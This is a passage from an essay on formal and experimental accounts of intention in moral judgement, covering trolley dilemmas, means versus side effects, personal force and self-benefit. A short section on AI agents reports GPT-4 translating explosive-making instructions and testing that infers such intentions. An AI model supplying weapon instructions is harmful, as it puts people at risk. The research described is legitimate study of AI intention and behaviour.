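A set passes the first condition if its entry is at least −1. In Switch, forcing the trolley to hit the workman doesn't save the five, so six people die and the set fails. Forcing both the hit and the survival of the five gives −1, which passes, but forcing the survival of the five alone also passes. The larger set therefore isn't minimal, and the hit is not intended.

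In Footbridge, if the trolley hits the heavy man whatever the passer-by does, he stops it and the five live. Doing nothing then yields −1, the same as pushing, so the hit passes the test. The only smaller set is the empty one, which fails because doing nothing then yields −5. The hit is therefore intended. It passes by a tie, but if pushing took the passer-by any effort, doing nothing would be strictly better when the hit is guaranteed.

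The same arithmetic can show whether an agent intends a gain to herself. Suppose the driver who swerves to save five strangers knows that the man on the verge has left her his house, and that the house is worth r lives to her. If the five were safe anyway, swerving would yield r − 1 and staying on course would yield 0. When r is 1 or less, she would have no reason to swerve except to save the five, so under the definition she intends neither the death nor the inheritance. When r is more than 1, she would run the man down even if the five were safe, so she intends both. Asking only whether she would still swerve if the man survived would miss this, because she would still swerve to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly find that if the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people, the bystander intends his death as well as the rescue.

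The choice of reference set can also affect which outcomes count as intended. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. An annotator might therefore label the pay as intended or not, depending on what she thinks the man would otherwise have done.

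### Separating the collision from the death

So far, "hits" has also meant "kills". To separate the two, let B be 1 if the heavy man's body blocks the trolley and K be 1 if he dies, with B = A, K = B and F = 1 − B. The events are the same, and pushing still yields −1.

If we force B to be 1 while the passer-by does nothing, the man dies, the five live and the total is −1, so the passer-by intends the man to block the trolley. If we force only K to be 1, the man dies on the bridge, nothing stops the trolley and the total is −6. Some larger sets containing the death pass, but each also contains the blocking or the survival of the five, either of which passes without the death, so the death no longer counts as intended.

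The closeness problem therefore recurs in the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same pair of results for Loop, which has the same equations as Footbridge, and accept that intention depends on the model. They suggest using a single variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This resembles Harman's proposal not to divide an intention more finely than the agent does. Because intention depends on the model, two annotators can apply the formula correctly and still label a case differently if only one of them lists the death as a separate variable.

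Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, considered a legal version of the problem, in which a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. By the 2018 definition, he intends the explosion and the payout but not the passengers' deaths. Ashton kept that result and added a second category, oblique intent, for side effects whose probability is above a chosen threshold. This can be the probability given the act, or the probability given that the act achieves its purpose. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely given the act but certain if the owner collects, so he obliquely intends them by the second measure. Oblique intent is easier to apply because it requires no utilities, but like Sidgwick's definition, it cannot distinguish the death in Switch from the death in the divided version of Footbridge.

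Ashton also worried that the definition requires utilities for impossible events. To test whether the bomber intends the payout, we have to decide how much he would value an insurance payment for a plane that never exploded.

### Artificial agents

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapted the definition to AI systems. They objected to the clause that picks out the best possible result. Suppose a recommendation algorithm scores points when a user watches, and scores most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under that clause, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the case where the user is asleep, even though it cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. Their version instead guarantees an outcome only in particular circumstances, and requires the set of circumstances to be minimal as well. They proved that, under this version,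 an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world.

Since researchers usually can't inspect that model, they also proposed a behavioural test in which they guarantee the outcome in the real situation and see whether the system acts differently. The two definitions agree if the system always chooses the best option, whatever the researchers change, and departs from its alternative only when doing so is strictly better. One game-playing agent, trained with a coin always at the far end of the level, still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

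The test was less reliable with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack, GPT-4 urged him to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and his co-authors offered two other explanations. The added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Bennett's difficulty about what else to change applies here too, because adding a sentence to a prompt can change much more than one variable.

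*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach in a set of multiple-choice tests. For example, a model might recommend a painkiller for a headache and then be told that the user has already taken one. If it switches to another helpful option, it is scored as having intended to help. The largest models of the time scored almost perfectly. However, a model that simply picked a sensible answer to each question would also score well, so the tests may measure competence as much as intention.

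Researchers still disagree about which systems can have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, without modelling what those actions cause. These agents might count as wanting what earns them reward, but it is doubtful that they have beliefs about how to get it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, calls agreement on a formal definition an open problem. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward's definition to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. An annotator following that rule would need to know why the developers built the system as they did, which a record of its behaviour may not show.

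## How intention changes human moral judgement

A formula can class the death in Footbridge as intended and the death in Switch as a side effect, but this doesn't show whether anyone's moral judgement depends on the difference. Psychologists have tested this by changing the agent's intention in a story while keeping the rest the same. They have used two designs. In one, the agent always knows that somebody will be harmed, and the harm is either a means or a side effect. In the other, the agent either expects the harm or has no idea that it will happen. Papers using each design report an effect of "intention", but "unintended" means a side effect in the first design and an accident in the second.

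### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Switch and Footbridge differ in too many ways to isolate intention, so *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) uses pairs of stories that differ in a single feature. In one pair, Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. Hitting the man will slow the boxcar and save five people. Dennis can pull a lever that saves the five by sending the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man off a footbridge in front of it. Both agents pull a lever and both victims fall from a bridge into the boxcar's path, but only Evan needs the victim to be there to save the five.

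Six pairs varied intention in this way. Six others compared acting with failing to act, and another six compared harm through physical contact with harm at a distance. The participants were 332 volunteers who came to a public website, and a quarter of them had studied moral philosophy. They rated each harmful act or omission from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 meaning permissible.

In all six intention pairs, participants rated harm as a means as less permissible than harm as a side effect. The average gap was 0.50 points for Evan and Dennis, between 0.24 and 0.30 in four other pairs, and 1.12 in the last. Cushman and his co-authors also divided each gap by its standard deviation, which measures how much it varied from person to person. The resulting effect sizes ranged from 0.15 to 0.70, and five of the six were below 0.3. The gap between acting and failing to act averaged 0.9 points,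 about twice the average intention gap.

Participants whose answers fitted one of the three patterns then saw the two stories side by side and explained why they had rated them differently. In 81% of the explanations for pairs that contrasted an act with an omission, participants named a difference that could account for their ratings. They did so in 60% of the explanations for physical contact pairs and only 32% for intention pairs. In 22% of the explanations for intention pairs, participants said they didn't know how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between the stories. Others said they had clicked the wrong button, or assumed that the victim would escape when the story said he wouldn't.

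People can respond to the difference between a means and a side effect without being able to state it, so the reasons they give for a verdict are poor evidence of whether intention influenced it. Annotators who label intention without a written definition may also be unable to say what they are looking for.

Loop can similarly be compared with Man-in-Front, a variant in which a boulder sits on the looping track behind the one man. The boulder would stop the trolley without him, so hitting him is a side effect. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, a large online study, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) found that 72% of participants thought it permissible to throw the switch in Man-in-Front, against 56% in Loop. The answers fitted the doctrine of double effect, and Hauser and colleagues saw little variation with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

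Later researchers have not always found this gap. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, collected results for the same two cases. John Mikhail had found a gap like Hauser's, with 62% approving in Man-in-Front and 48% in Loop. But Zimmerman found 89% approval in both cases, and May, in an unpublished study, found 77% in both.

Feltz and May considered whether some readers might see the side effect as intentional because it is bad, as people did in Joshua Knobe's experiments, and so judge it like a means. They pointed out that approval would then have been equally low in both cases, but it was equally high. In several studies, people saw harm as a side effect as less intentional than harm as a means.

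In one of those studies, Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effect also changes how people represent an event in nonmoral terms. They argue that the distinction influences moral judgement through those representations. This would help explain why people respond to the distinction without being able to cite a principle. They may see a side effect as less intentional, and so judge it less harshly.

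### Contact and personal force

Far more people distinguish Switch from Footbridge than Man-in-Front from Loop. Feltz and May give 85% and 12% as example approval rates for Switch and Footbridge, but personal force may account for part of that gap.

To estimate the effect of intention more generally, Feltz and May carried out a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 101 comparisons and 24,058 participants. They included unpublished studies because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Some stories did not involve life and death, such as one in which spilled bleach is running towards five rare books. Someone can save them either by diverting the bleach towards a single rare book or by using that book to divert it.

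The studies measured judgement in different ways, so Feltz and May calculated three averages. When different people rated the means and side-effect stories on a scale, the gap was 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.06). When the same people rated both, the standardised change was 0.57 (0.44 to 0.69). When people answered yes or no, the log odds ratio was 1.59 (1.15 to 2.02), so the odds of approving of harm were about five times as high when it was a side effect as when it was a means. At that ratio, if 50% of a group approved of harm as a means, about 83% would approve of it as a side effect.

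Feltz and May describe the overall difference as small, although 0.87 standard deviations would count as large by the usual rule of thumb. The figure does not measure the effect of intention alone. In most of the comparisons, as in Switch and Footbridge, the harm involved bodily contact when it was a means but not when it was a side effect, and contact was the main influence on the size of the gap. The averages also combine judgements of what is acceptable with answers about what the participant would choose, and Tassy and colleagues found that the two can differ.

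The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues had already suggested in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009) that intention and personal force strengthen each other's effect on moral judgement. Their dilemmas varied whether a death was a means or a side effect, and whether the agent caused it by personal force. Participants objected most when the agent used personal force on someone whose death was a means. Their objection was stronger than the separate effects of force and intention would predict, a pattern statisticians call an interaction.

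The figures here for the size of the original effects come from researchers who later planned to repeat the experiments. A referee in the published reviews of the replication quotes a draft of their plan, which gave an effect of 0.46 standard deviations for personal force and 0.47 for whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The final version gave 0.4 for personal force and 0.28 for the interaction between the two. Another referee noted that Greene and his colleagues had also analysed a wider collection of dilemmas, which confirmed several of their findings but showed that trolley problems were unusual in other respects.

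### The replication in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) reported the replication in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They collected complete answers from people in 45 countries, 27,502 in all, and grouped the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Each participant read one trolley dilemma and then one with the same structure about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

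To measure the effect of personal force, Bago and colleagues compared a dilemma in which the agent uses a switch to drop a man off the footbridge through a trapdoor with one in which the agent pushes him off with a pole. The man's death was a means in both. To test how personal force interacts with harm as a means, they used four dilemmas. Switch involves neither, Loop involves only harm as a means, and Footbridge involves both. In the fourth, the agent runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks someone off the bridge on the way, so the agent uses personal force but the death is a side effect.

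The researchers planned to exclude anyone who found the material confusing, failed an attention check or already knew dilemmas of this kind. More than half of the participants already knew them. Together, the exclusion rules removed about 81% of the sample, leaving 1,569 people for the trolley test of personal force and 3,984 for the trolley test of the interaction. The table shows the trolley results for those who remained.

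| Cluster | Lower rating for a means than for a side effect | Lower rating with personal force | Extra drop when both are present |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eastern | 0.99 points (0.41 SD) | 0.85 points (0.38 SD) | No clear effect |
| Southern | 1.47 points (0.64 SD) | 1.10 points (0.51 SD) | 1.00 points, inconclusive |
| Western | 1.46 points (0.70 SD) | 0.59 points (0.29 SD) | 1.23 points |

"SD" stands for standard deviation. Bago and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable if there is an effect of roughly the expected size as if there is none. The researchers treated a factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect and a factor below one tenth as strong evidence against one.

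Personal force and the difference between means and side effect both passed the threshold in all three clusters, for the trolley and the speedboat. The interaction between them passed it easily in the Western cluster for both kinds of dilemma, although it was about half as large for the speedboat. The Bayes factor for the interaction was 9.4 for the trolley and 0.4 for the speedboat in the Southern cluster, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the Eastern cluster. None of these four figures is strong evidence for or against the interaction. The Southern sample for this test was also well short of the size the researchers had planned.

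The paper's abstract calls the evidence for the interaction inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, while its conclusion says that the interaction replicated in the Southern and Western ones. The abstract is more careful, because the Southern evidence became strong only when the researchers did not exclude people who already knew such dilemmas, and then only for the trolley dilemma.

Greene had warned, in a signed comment in the published reviews, that familiarity with the dilemmas could shrink the difference the experiment was meant to measure. A person who knows Footbridge and thinks it wrong to push the man may recall that verdict when she reads the trapdoor version, and give the same answer for consistency. He also cited evidence that people judge Switch more harshly if they have just read Footbridge. However, the interaction was about as large or larger when Bago and colleagues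 included the familiar participants. They could not tell whether familiarity itself caused this or whether those participants differed in some other way, such as education.

Keeping everyone who finished the survey in the analysis made more difference to the effect of intention. For the trolley dilemmas, the effect fell to 0.17 standard deviations in the Eastern cluster, 0.40 in the Southern and 0.34 in the Western. The direction was the same in every cluster and the evidence was still strong, but the size of the effect depends on who is in the sample.

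The measured effect of intention also depends on which stories researchers compare. Bago and colleagues compared Switch with the trapdoor version of Footbridge. The Western gap of 1.46 points is 18% of their scale, whereas the gap between Evan and Dennis was 8% of Cushman's. Unlike Dennis's victim, the workman in Switch doesn't fall from a bridge, and some people may object to dropping a man into danger whatever the reason. The two groups of participants also came from successive experiments, so they were not randomly assigned between the two stories. The larger gap may therefore reflect more than intention.

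Touch by itself seems to matter less than force. Bago and colleagues compared pushing the man by hand with pushing him with a pole and, like Greene, found no evidence of a difference. In Cushman's experiment, the man who touched his victim also pushed him, so the effect of contact could be partly due to force.

Disapproval of personal force and of harm as a means appeared in every cluster, but it may not be universal, because most of the participants were young, educated people with internet access and the study did not try to reach small-scale societies. The researchers had also expected both features to matter more in collectivist countries, where people put more emphasis on obligations to the group, but the planned tests of that prediction were inconclusive.

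### Accidents, attempts and completed harms

In the other design, researchers vary what the agent expects and, separately, what happens. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) wrote an example for their brain stimulation study, *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*. Steve and Nathan are stacking goods in a shop. Steve puts a box on the shelf above Nathan, thinking either that the shelf will hold or that it will break. The shelf then either holds, or breaks and injures Nathan.

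| | Nathan is unhurt | Nathan is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Steve thinks the shelf will hold | Neutral act | Accident |
| Steve thinks the shelf will break | Attempt | Completed harm |

In ordinary life, people who mean harm cause more of it than people who don't, so it is hard to tell whether an observer is reacting to the intention or to the damage. The four stories separate the two by including a failed attempt, where there is a bad intention but no damage, and an accident, where there is damage but no bad intention.

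Steve gains nothing in any of the four stories. Leloup and colleagues excluded any benefit to the agent from all 64 situations they wrote. They also excluded omissions, physical contact and any stated relationship between the two people, since all of these can influence moral judgement. This makes the effect of intention easier to see, but answers to these stories cannot show how people judge self-benefit, or whether a gain to the agent makes a bad intention seem worse. Answering those questions requires stories that vary both intention and self-benefit.

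Cushman's experiments, published in 2008, showed the pattern Kupfer and colleagues describe, in which the harm done affects blame and punishment more than it affects judgements of how wrong or permissible an act was. Someone may therefore think Steve's failed attempt was about as wrong as the completed harm but still want to punish it less. Feltz and May cited this research when they left studies of blame and punishment out of their meta-analysis.

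Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, compared the roles of intention and outcome in judgements of blame. They recruited 623 people through a Chinese survey platform and assigned each to read six stories about either neutral acts, accidents, attempts or completed harms. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how intentional each act was, how much harm it did and how much blame the person deserved. When intention ratings rose by one standard deviation and harm ratings stayed the same, blame rose by 0.70 standard deviations. The corresponding figure for harm was 0.26.

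These figures probably overstate how much a described intention changes blame. Li and colleagues first tested eight stories and dropped two because readers did not reliably recognise the bad intention in them, which left the stories where the intention was clearest. They also predicted blame from participants' own ratings of intention rather than from the version each participant had read. If readers who already blame someone are inclined to call the act intentional, part of the 0.70 may come from blame affecting the ratings of intention.

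Praise, by contrast, depended more on the outcome than on the intention in a parallel experiment with 628 people and six stories about helping. In further experiments, Li and colleagues varied whose perspective the participant took. Those who judged a harm to someone else based blame mainly on intention, but those who imagined the harm happening to themselves gave more weight to the outcome. Intention also influenced blame more when the harm was minor than when it was severe, but only for harm to someone else.

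The weight people give to intention also varies between societies. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. People in all ten took some account of whether an act was deliberate and whether there were mitigating circumstances, but how much these factors mattered differed greatly between societies and depended partly on the kind of offence. A large effect of intention in American or Chinese volunteers may therefore not be as large in other populations.

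Bago and colleagues cite this research and a study of a Mayan community when they say that people in small-scale societies also tend to be sensitive to intention. The Mayan study compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and Feltz and May included it in their meta-analysis. But Barrett and his co-authors asked whether people excuse those who did not act on purpose, so their results don't show whether the same people would distinguish Loop from Man-in-Front.

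### Why one effect cannot stand in for the other

Harm as a means, harm as a side effect and accidental harm differ in whether the agent aims at the harm and whether she foresees it.

| | Aims at the harm | Foresees the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | Yes | Yes |
| Side effect | No | Yes |
| Accident | No | No |

Evan and Dennis both know that a man will die, and they differ only in whether they aim at the collision. An agent who causes harm by accident and one who means harm also differ in what they foresee. In the shop story, what Steve foresees may be the only difference. He thinks the shelf will break, but readers are not told that he wants Nathan hurt. Most will assume he does, because the story gives no other reason for him to put the box there. But he could be in a hurry and not care what happens to Nathan. The injury would then be a side effect, even though the researchers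 label it intentional.

Suppose that everyone followed Sidgwick and treated all foreseen harm as intended. They would condemn Steve much more when he expected the shelf to break than when he did not, so an experiment comparing accidental with intentional harm would show a large effect of intention. But they would judge Evan and Dennis alike. A large effect in such an experiment can therefore occur even if people do not distinguish harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, so it is not evidence that they do.

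Bago and colleagues report an effect of 0.70 for intention in the Western cluster, and Li and colleagues report 0.70 for intention in judgements of blame, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first is the difference between two groups' average ratings, in standard deviations. The second is the slope of a line that relates blame to perceived intention. If we treat that slope as a simple correlation between blame and membership of one of two equal groups, which is only a rough approximation, it corresponds to a difference of about two standard deviations. The studies also asked for different verdicts. Bago and colleagues asked whether an act is acceptable, and Li and colleagues asked how much the person is to blame.

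Labels can also lead readers to confuse side effects with accidents. Readers who forget that the "accidental" harms of Christensen and colleagues are side effects might expect those dilemmas to produce the large differences found in stories like Steve's. If a collection labels both side effects and accidents "unintended", the average difference between its "intended" and "unintended" stories will depend on its mix of the two. If most of the unintended harms are accidents, a language model could show a strong effect of intention while giving identical answers to Loop and Man-in-Front. The people in Zimmerman's study, taken as a group, also gave identical answers to those two dilemmas. When nobody in a dilemma uses personal force, studies suggest that people judge harm used as a means only slightly differently from harm as a side effect, and sometimes no differently.

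## Benefit to the agent: what it means and how people judge it

Steve gains nothing by putting the box on the shelf, and neither Evan nor Dennis gains by pulling his lever. In scenarios where the agent does benefit, researchers may mean any of four things by "benefit".

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent alone gains | Jane goes to see a new film |
| The agent is among those saved | A passenger throws someone out of a lifeboat to save the others and herself |
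| The agent gains privately at another's cost | An executive pads his expense account |
| The agent acts in order to gain | Jane gives blood to get a gift card |

The stories about Jane come from Carlson and Zaki's *Good deeds gone bad* (2018). The lifeboat example comes from *When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas*, and the executive example from *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015).

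One story can fit several of these descriptions. When the driver who is alone in her car swerves into the man on the verge, only she gains, he is harmed, and she presumably swerves in order to live. The passenger in the lifeboat, however, might be thinking only of the others. Only "acts in order to gain" describes a motive. The other three descriptions concern who gains and who loses, so a story that fits any of them counts as self-benefit whatever the agent's reasons.

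### Gain without a selfish motive

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price. Fair prices are good for trade, so we can't tell from them whether he is honest on principle or only wants customers. A rival who was honest on principle would charge the same prices and make the same money. Kant thought both would be doing what duty requires, but he gave moral credit only for doing it out of duty. Carlson and Zaki list Kant among the thinkers for whom any benefit to the helper makes a good deed impure. The example supports a narrower claim, since the principled rival also profits and loses no credit for it.

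In his research on helping, the psychologist Daniel Batson similarly distinguished ultimate goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which she wants as steps towards an ultimate goal. If Jane volunteers at a soup kitchen to improve her reputation, feeding people is an instrumental goal. If she volunteers to feed people and her reputation also improves, that is a side effect, and Batson would still call her motive altruistic.

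His terms sort benefits the way philosophers sort harms, into ends, means and side effects. We can also apply the counterfactual test to benefits, by asking whether Jane would still volunteer if nobody could find out. The test has the same weakness as before. If she wants both to help and to be admired, and either would be enough to get her to the soup kitchen, she would go even without the admiration, just as Louis would still have planted his bomb if only one of his victims had been going to die anyway.

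### May one favour oneself?

Utilitarians hold that we should do as much good as possible for everyone affected, and as Kahane and colleagues stress, the agent gets no special priority. If the driver swerves to save herself and four passengers, she does as much good as she would by saving five strangers, and the benefit to herself makes her act neither better nor worse. The view is also very demanding, since it can require her to die for strangers or, on some versions, to give them most of her income.

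Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He argued that morality should permit people to give their own interests extra weight, because people naturally care about their own lives more than an impartial observer would. If the weight is M, a person may decline to do what is best, provided that the outcome is worse by no more than M times what she would have lost by doing it. Suppose that M is 3 and the driver could save two strangers by going over the edge herself. She may stay on the road, because the outcome would be worse by one life, which is less than three times the one life she would lose by going over.

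The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that such a permission also allows people to do harm. Suppose the driver can avoid going over the edge only by running down two strangers. The outcome is again worse by one life, and she would again die otherwise, so the permission lets her run them down. Many people would be horrified if she killed two strangers to save herself, even though they would not expect her to die for two strangers. Scheffler could limit the permission to failing to help, but he would then need a distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and his book had argued that nobody had given a satisfactory rationale for special restrictions on doing harm.

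An impartial utilitarian can also ask why the driver's life should count for three when each of the strangers could claim the same weight for his own. But she need not want people to calculate the effects of everything they do. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) notes that some modern utilitarians ask people to follow general rules that impartially do the most good. A rule that lets people attend to their own needs first might qualify, since they usually know those needs best.

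Thomson's change of mind about Switch rests on an argument about who should bear the loss that a good deed requires. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she gives the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. She thinks that he may not then turn it onto the workman, just as someone who wants to give to charity may not take the money from a stranger. He doesn't have to turn it onto himself either, because no one is morally required to sacrifice that much. The ordinary version of Switch lacks this third option, but Thomson argues that if the bystander would have refused to sacrifice himself, he can't decently sacrifice the workman instead. A critic might answer that his refusal would show only how much people fear death, and that five deaths are still worse than one.

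*The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser gave people the same three options. Of the participants, 48% chose to turn the trolley onto the other person, the option Thomson rules out. Another 33% chose to turn it onto themselves, and the rest chose to do nothing.

English judges faced a real case in 1884. Tom Dudley, Edwin Stephens, Edmund Brooks and a seventeen-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, had been adrift in an open boat for almost three weeks. Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, who was already very weak, and the three men fed on his body until a ship picked them up four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that Parker would probably have died before them. In the terms used here, the killing was instrumental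 harm, the agents were among those saved, and the victim would probably have died anyway.

The court held that necessity was no defence to murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, objected that such a defence would let the person who benefits from a killing decide whether it was necessary. Even a utilitarian can accept this objection, because someone whose own life is at stake may well overestimate the need to take another's. That risk is a reason to be stricter about killings that save the killer than about killings that save only other people, even when the number of lives is the same. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

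### Harm that saves the agent

Christensen and colleagues cite *Morality and Self-Interest*, a 2007 collection edited by the philosopher Paul Bloomfield, for the claim that people more readily accept acts that benefit themselves. The collection contains philosophers' essays on how a person's own good relates to the demands of morality. Such essays can show that the two may conflict and that philosophers disagree about what to do in those cases, but an experiment is needed to establish how often people favour themselves in a dilemma.

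A better source for the claim is a 2008 experiment by Moore and others, which Sachdeva and colleagues summarise. Participants read 24 dilemmas and were more likely to approve of sacrificing someone when the decision-maker belonged to the group in danger. This approval does not prove selfishness because, as Sachdeva and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who refuses the sacrifice also lets the rest of the group die.

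*Meanness trumps language*, a study of bilingual speakers, found a similar effect. The odds that participants would choose to sacrifice one person for several were 1.38 times as high when the choice also benefited them (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.88). At that ratio, if half of a group would make the sacrifice for others, about 58% would do so when they were among those saved. Self-benefit made less difference when the victim was going to die anyway. The victim's fate also had a larger effect than self-benefit, as the odds of choosing the sacrifice were 2.70 times as high when the victim would die anyway. A collection in which most self-beneficial dilemmas have doomed victims could therefore make self-benefit look more important than it is.

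Kahane and colleagues doubted that people accept these sacrifices out of impartial concern for others. They gave 194 Americans four dilemmas in which the agent harms someone at close quarters, including Footbridge, and asked how acceptable it was for people in business to break rules for their own gain. Participants who endorsed more of the sacrifices were more tolerant of the rule-breaking (a correlation of 0.25) and scored higher on psychopathy (0.29). When the researchers controlled for psychopathy, tolerance of rule-breaking no longer predicted how many sacrifices a person endorsed, although it still weakly predicted how wrong the person thought them. The correlations are small (0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variation between people), but they suggest that some people accept the sacrifice because they take moral rules lightly in general.

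This is hard to detect with the standard dilemma, because the option that saves the most lives always requires killing. Someone who cares about the total therefore gives the same answer as someone who doesn't much mind killing. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer describe newer designs that include stories in which the killing would do too little good to justify it. In studies of this kind, people with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice a life, but cared less about whether doing so would bring more good than harm. If the agent is also in danger, the answer is harder to interpret, because someone who mainly wants to live will also choose to kill.

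Sachdeva and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the action harms the agent. They gave 122 students in India and the United States dilemmas modelled on Switch and Footbridge, where the person who died was either a stranger or the decision-maker. In the Switch type, who died made no clear difference. On a scale from 1 to 6, students rated sacrificing themselves 3.87 and sacrificing the stranger 3.98. In the Footbridge type, they preferred sacrificing themselves (3.78) to sacrificing the stranger (3.31).

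In a second study, 422 students in Iran and the United States rated sacrifices in seven other settings from −3 (not appropriate at all) to 3 (definitely appropriate). The average rating was 0.82 for sacrificing oneself, −0.14 for sacrificing a stranger and −0.67 for sacrificing a close relative. Losing a child or a parent would harm the agent terribly, yet participants did not treat it as a form of self-sacrifice. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the two countries did not differ, but their test statistics would normally count as significant, so this finding is doubtful.

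### Would you do it, and would it be right?

A person who says she would save herself may still think that doing so is wrong. In the experiment by Tassy and colleagues, people were less willing to sacrifice a relative than to call the sacrifice acceptable. Varying the number of people saved affected neither their willingness nor their judgement. So if people answer differently when they are among those saved, the extra life is probably not the reason.

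Family ties can also change what people would do without changing what they think is right. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an experiment in which participants said they were more likely to kill one brother to save five other brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. They rated the two killings equally wrong. If attachment to one's own life works in the same way, self-benefit should influence answers to "Would you?" more than answers to "Is it acceptable?"

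The direction of the gap between willingness to act and judged acceptability depends on how researchers ask about acceptability. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to sacrifice one person for five, and how many people out of 100 would find their choice morally acceptable. Both groups rated the sacrifice's acceptability higher than their own likelihood of making it, whereas earlier studies had generally found the reverse. But Jiang and Harvey asked participants to predict other people's opinions, and someone can expect most people to approve of an act without approving of it themselves.

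### Good deeds that pay

Experiments on how people judge somebody else's gain have mostly used good deeds rather than killings. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) begins with Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years while he earned nearly $400,000 a year. When this became public, the outcry led to the company's collapse. Pallotta reported that the takings of one annual fundraiser then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

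In Newman and Cain's first experiment, participants read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection and does the work well. Only the workplace varied between stories. Participants who read that it was a homeless shelter rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9, and those who read that it was a coffee shop rated it at 5.62. He had the same selfish motive in both stories, but participants thought worse of him when he also helped the homeless. Newman and Cain call this the tainted-altruism effect. A third group read both stories and rated the man about equally in each, at 5.11 and 5.33, so the effect may depend on people seeing only one story.

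The effect extended to decisions about money. Participants imagined choosing between a promoter who charged a flat $10,000 and one who raised more but kept 5% of what he raised. Those who imagined running a charity gave up $173,470 on average before they would hire the second promoter, while those who imagined running a corporation gave up $59,090.

Newman and Cain attribute the effect to what people compare the act with. When someone does good for profit, people imagine him doing the same good for nothing and judge him worse by comparison, but when someone is merely selfish, they don't consider that he could have given to charity. To test this, Newman and Cain described a department-store owner who spends millions to improve his company's reputation. Participants rated him at 5.70 if he gave the money to charity and 6.34 if he spent it on advertising. Participants who were also reminded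 of what he could have done instead rated him higher for the gift (6.53) than for the advertising (5.49).

The first of those differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a replication was valuable. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the experiment with 501 Americans after registering their plan in advance. The gift scored 5.28 and the advertising 6.76, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations, which was larger than in the original. The reminder again reversed the gap. They also repeated the experiment with the promoters, excluding 30% of the participants under the original rules. Participants again thought the profit-making promoter less moral when he worked for a charity, and including everyone in the analysis made little difference.

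People do not always judge a good act that benefits the agent as worse than doing no good at all. Newman and Cain also asked people about a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. People rated Gap's morality at 7.12 when the description mentioned only the donation, 5.93 when it also mentioned that Gap kept the other half, and 5.86 when they heard nothing about the campaign. Mentioning Gap's share of the profit cancelled the moral credit for the donation but did not make Gap seem less moral than it did to people who heard nothing about the campaign. It did make people like and trust Gap less than those who heard nothing.

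### Motive and by-product

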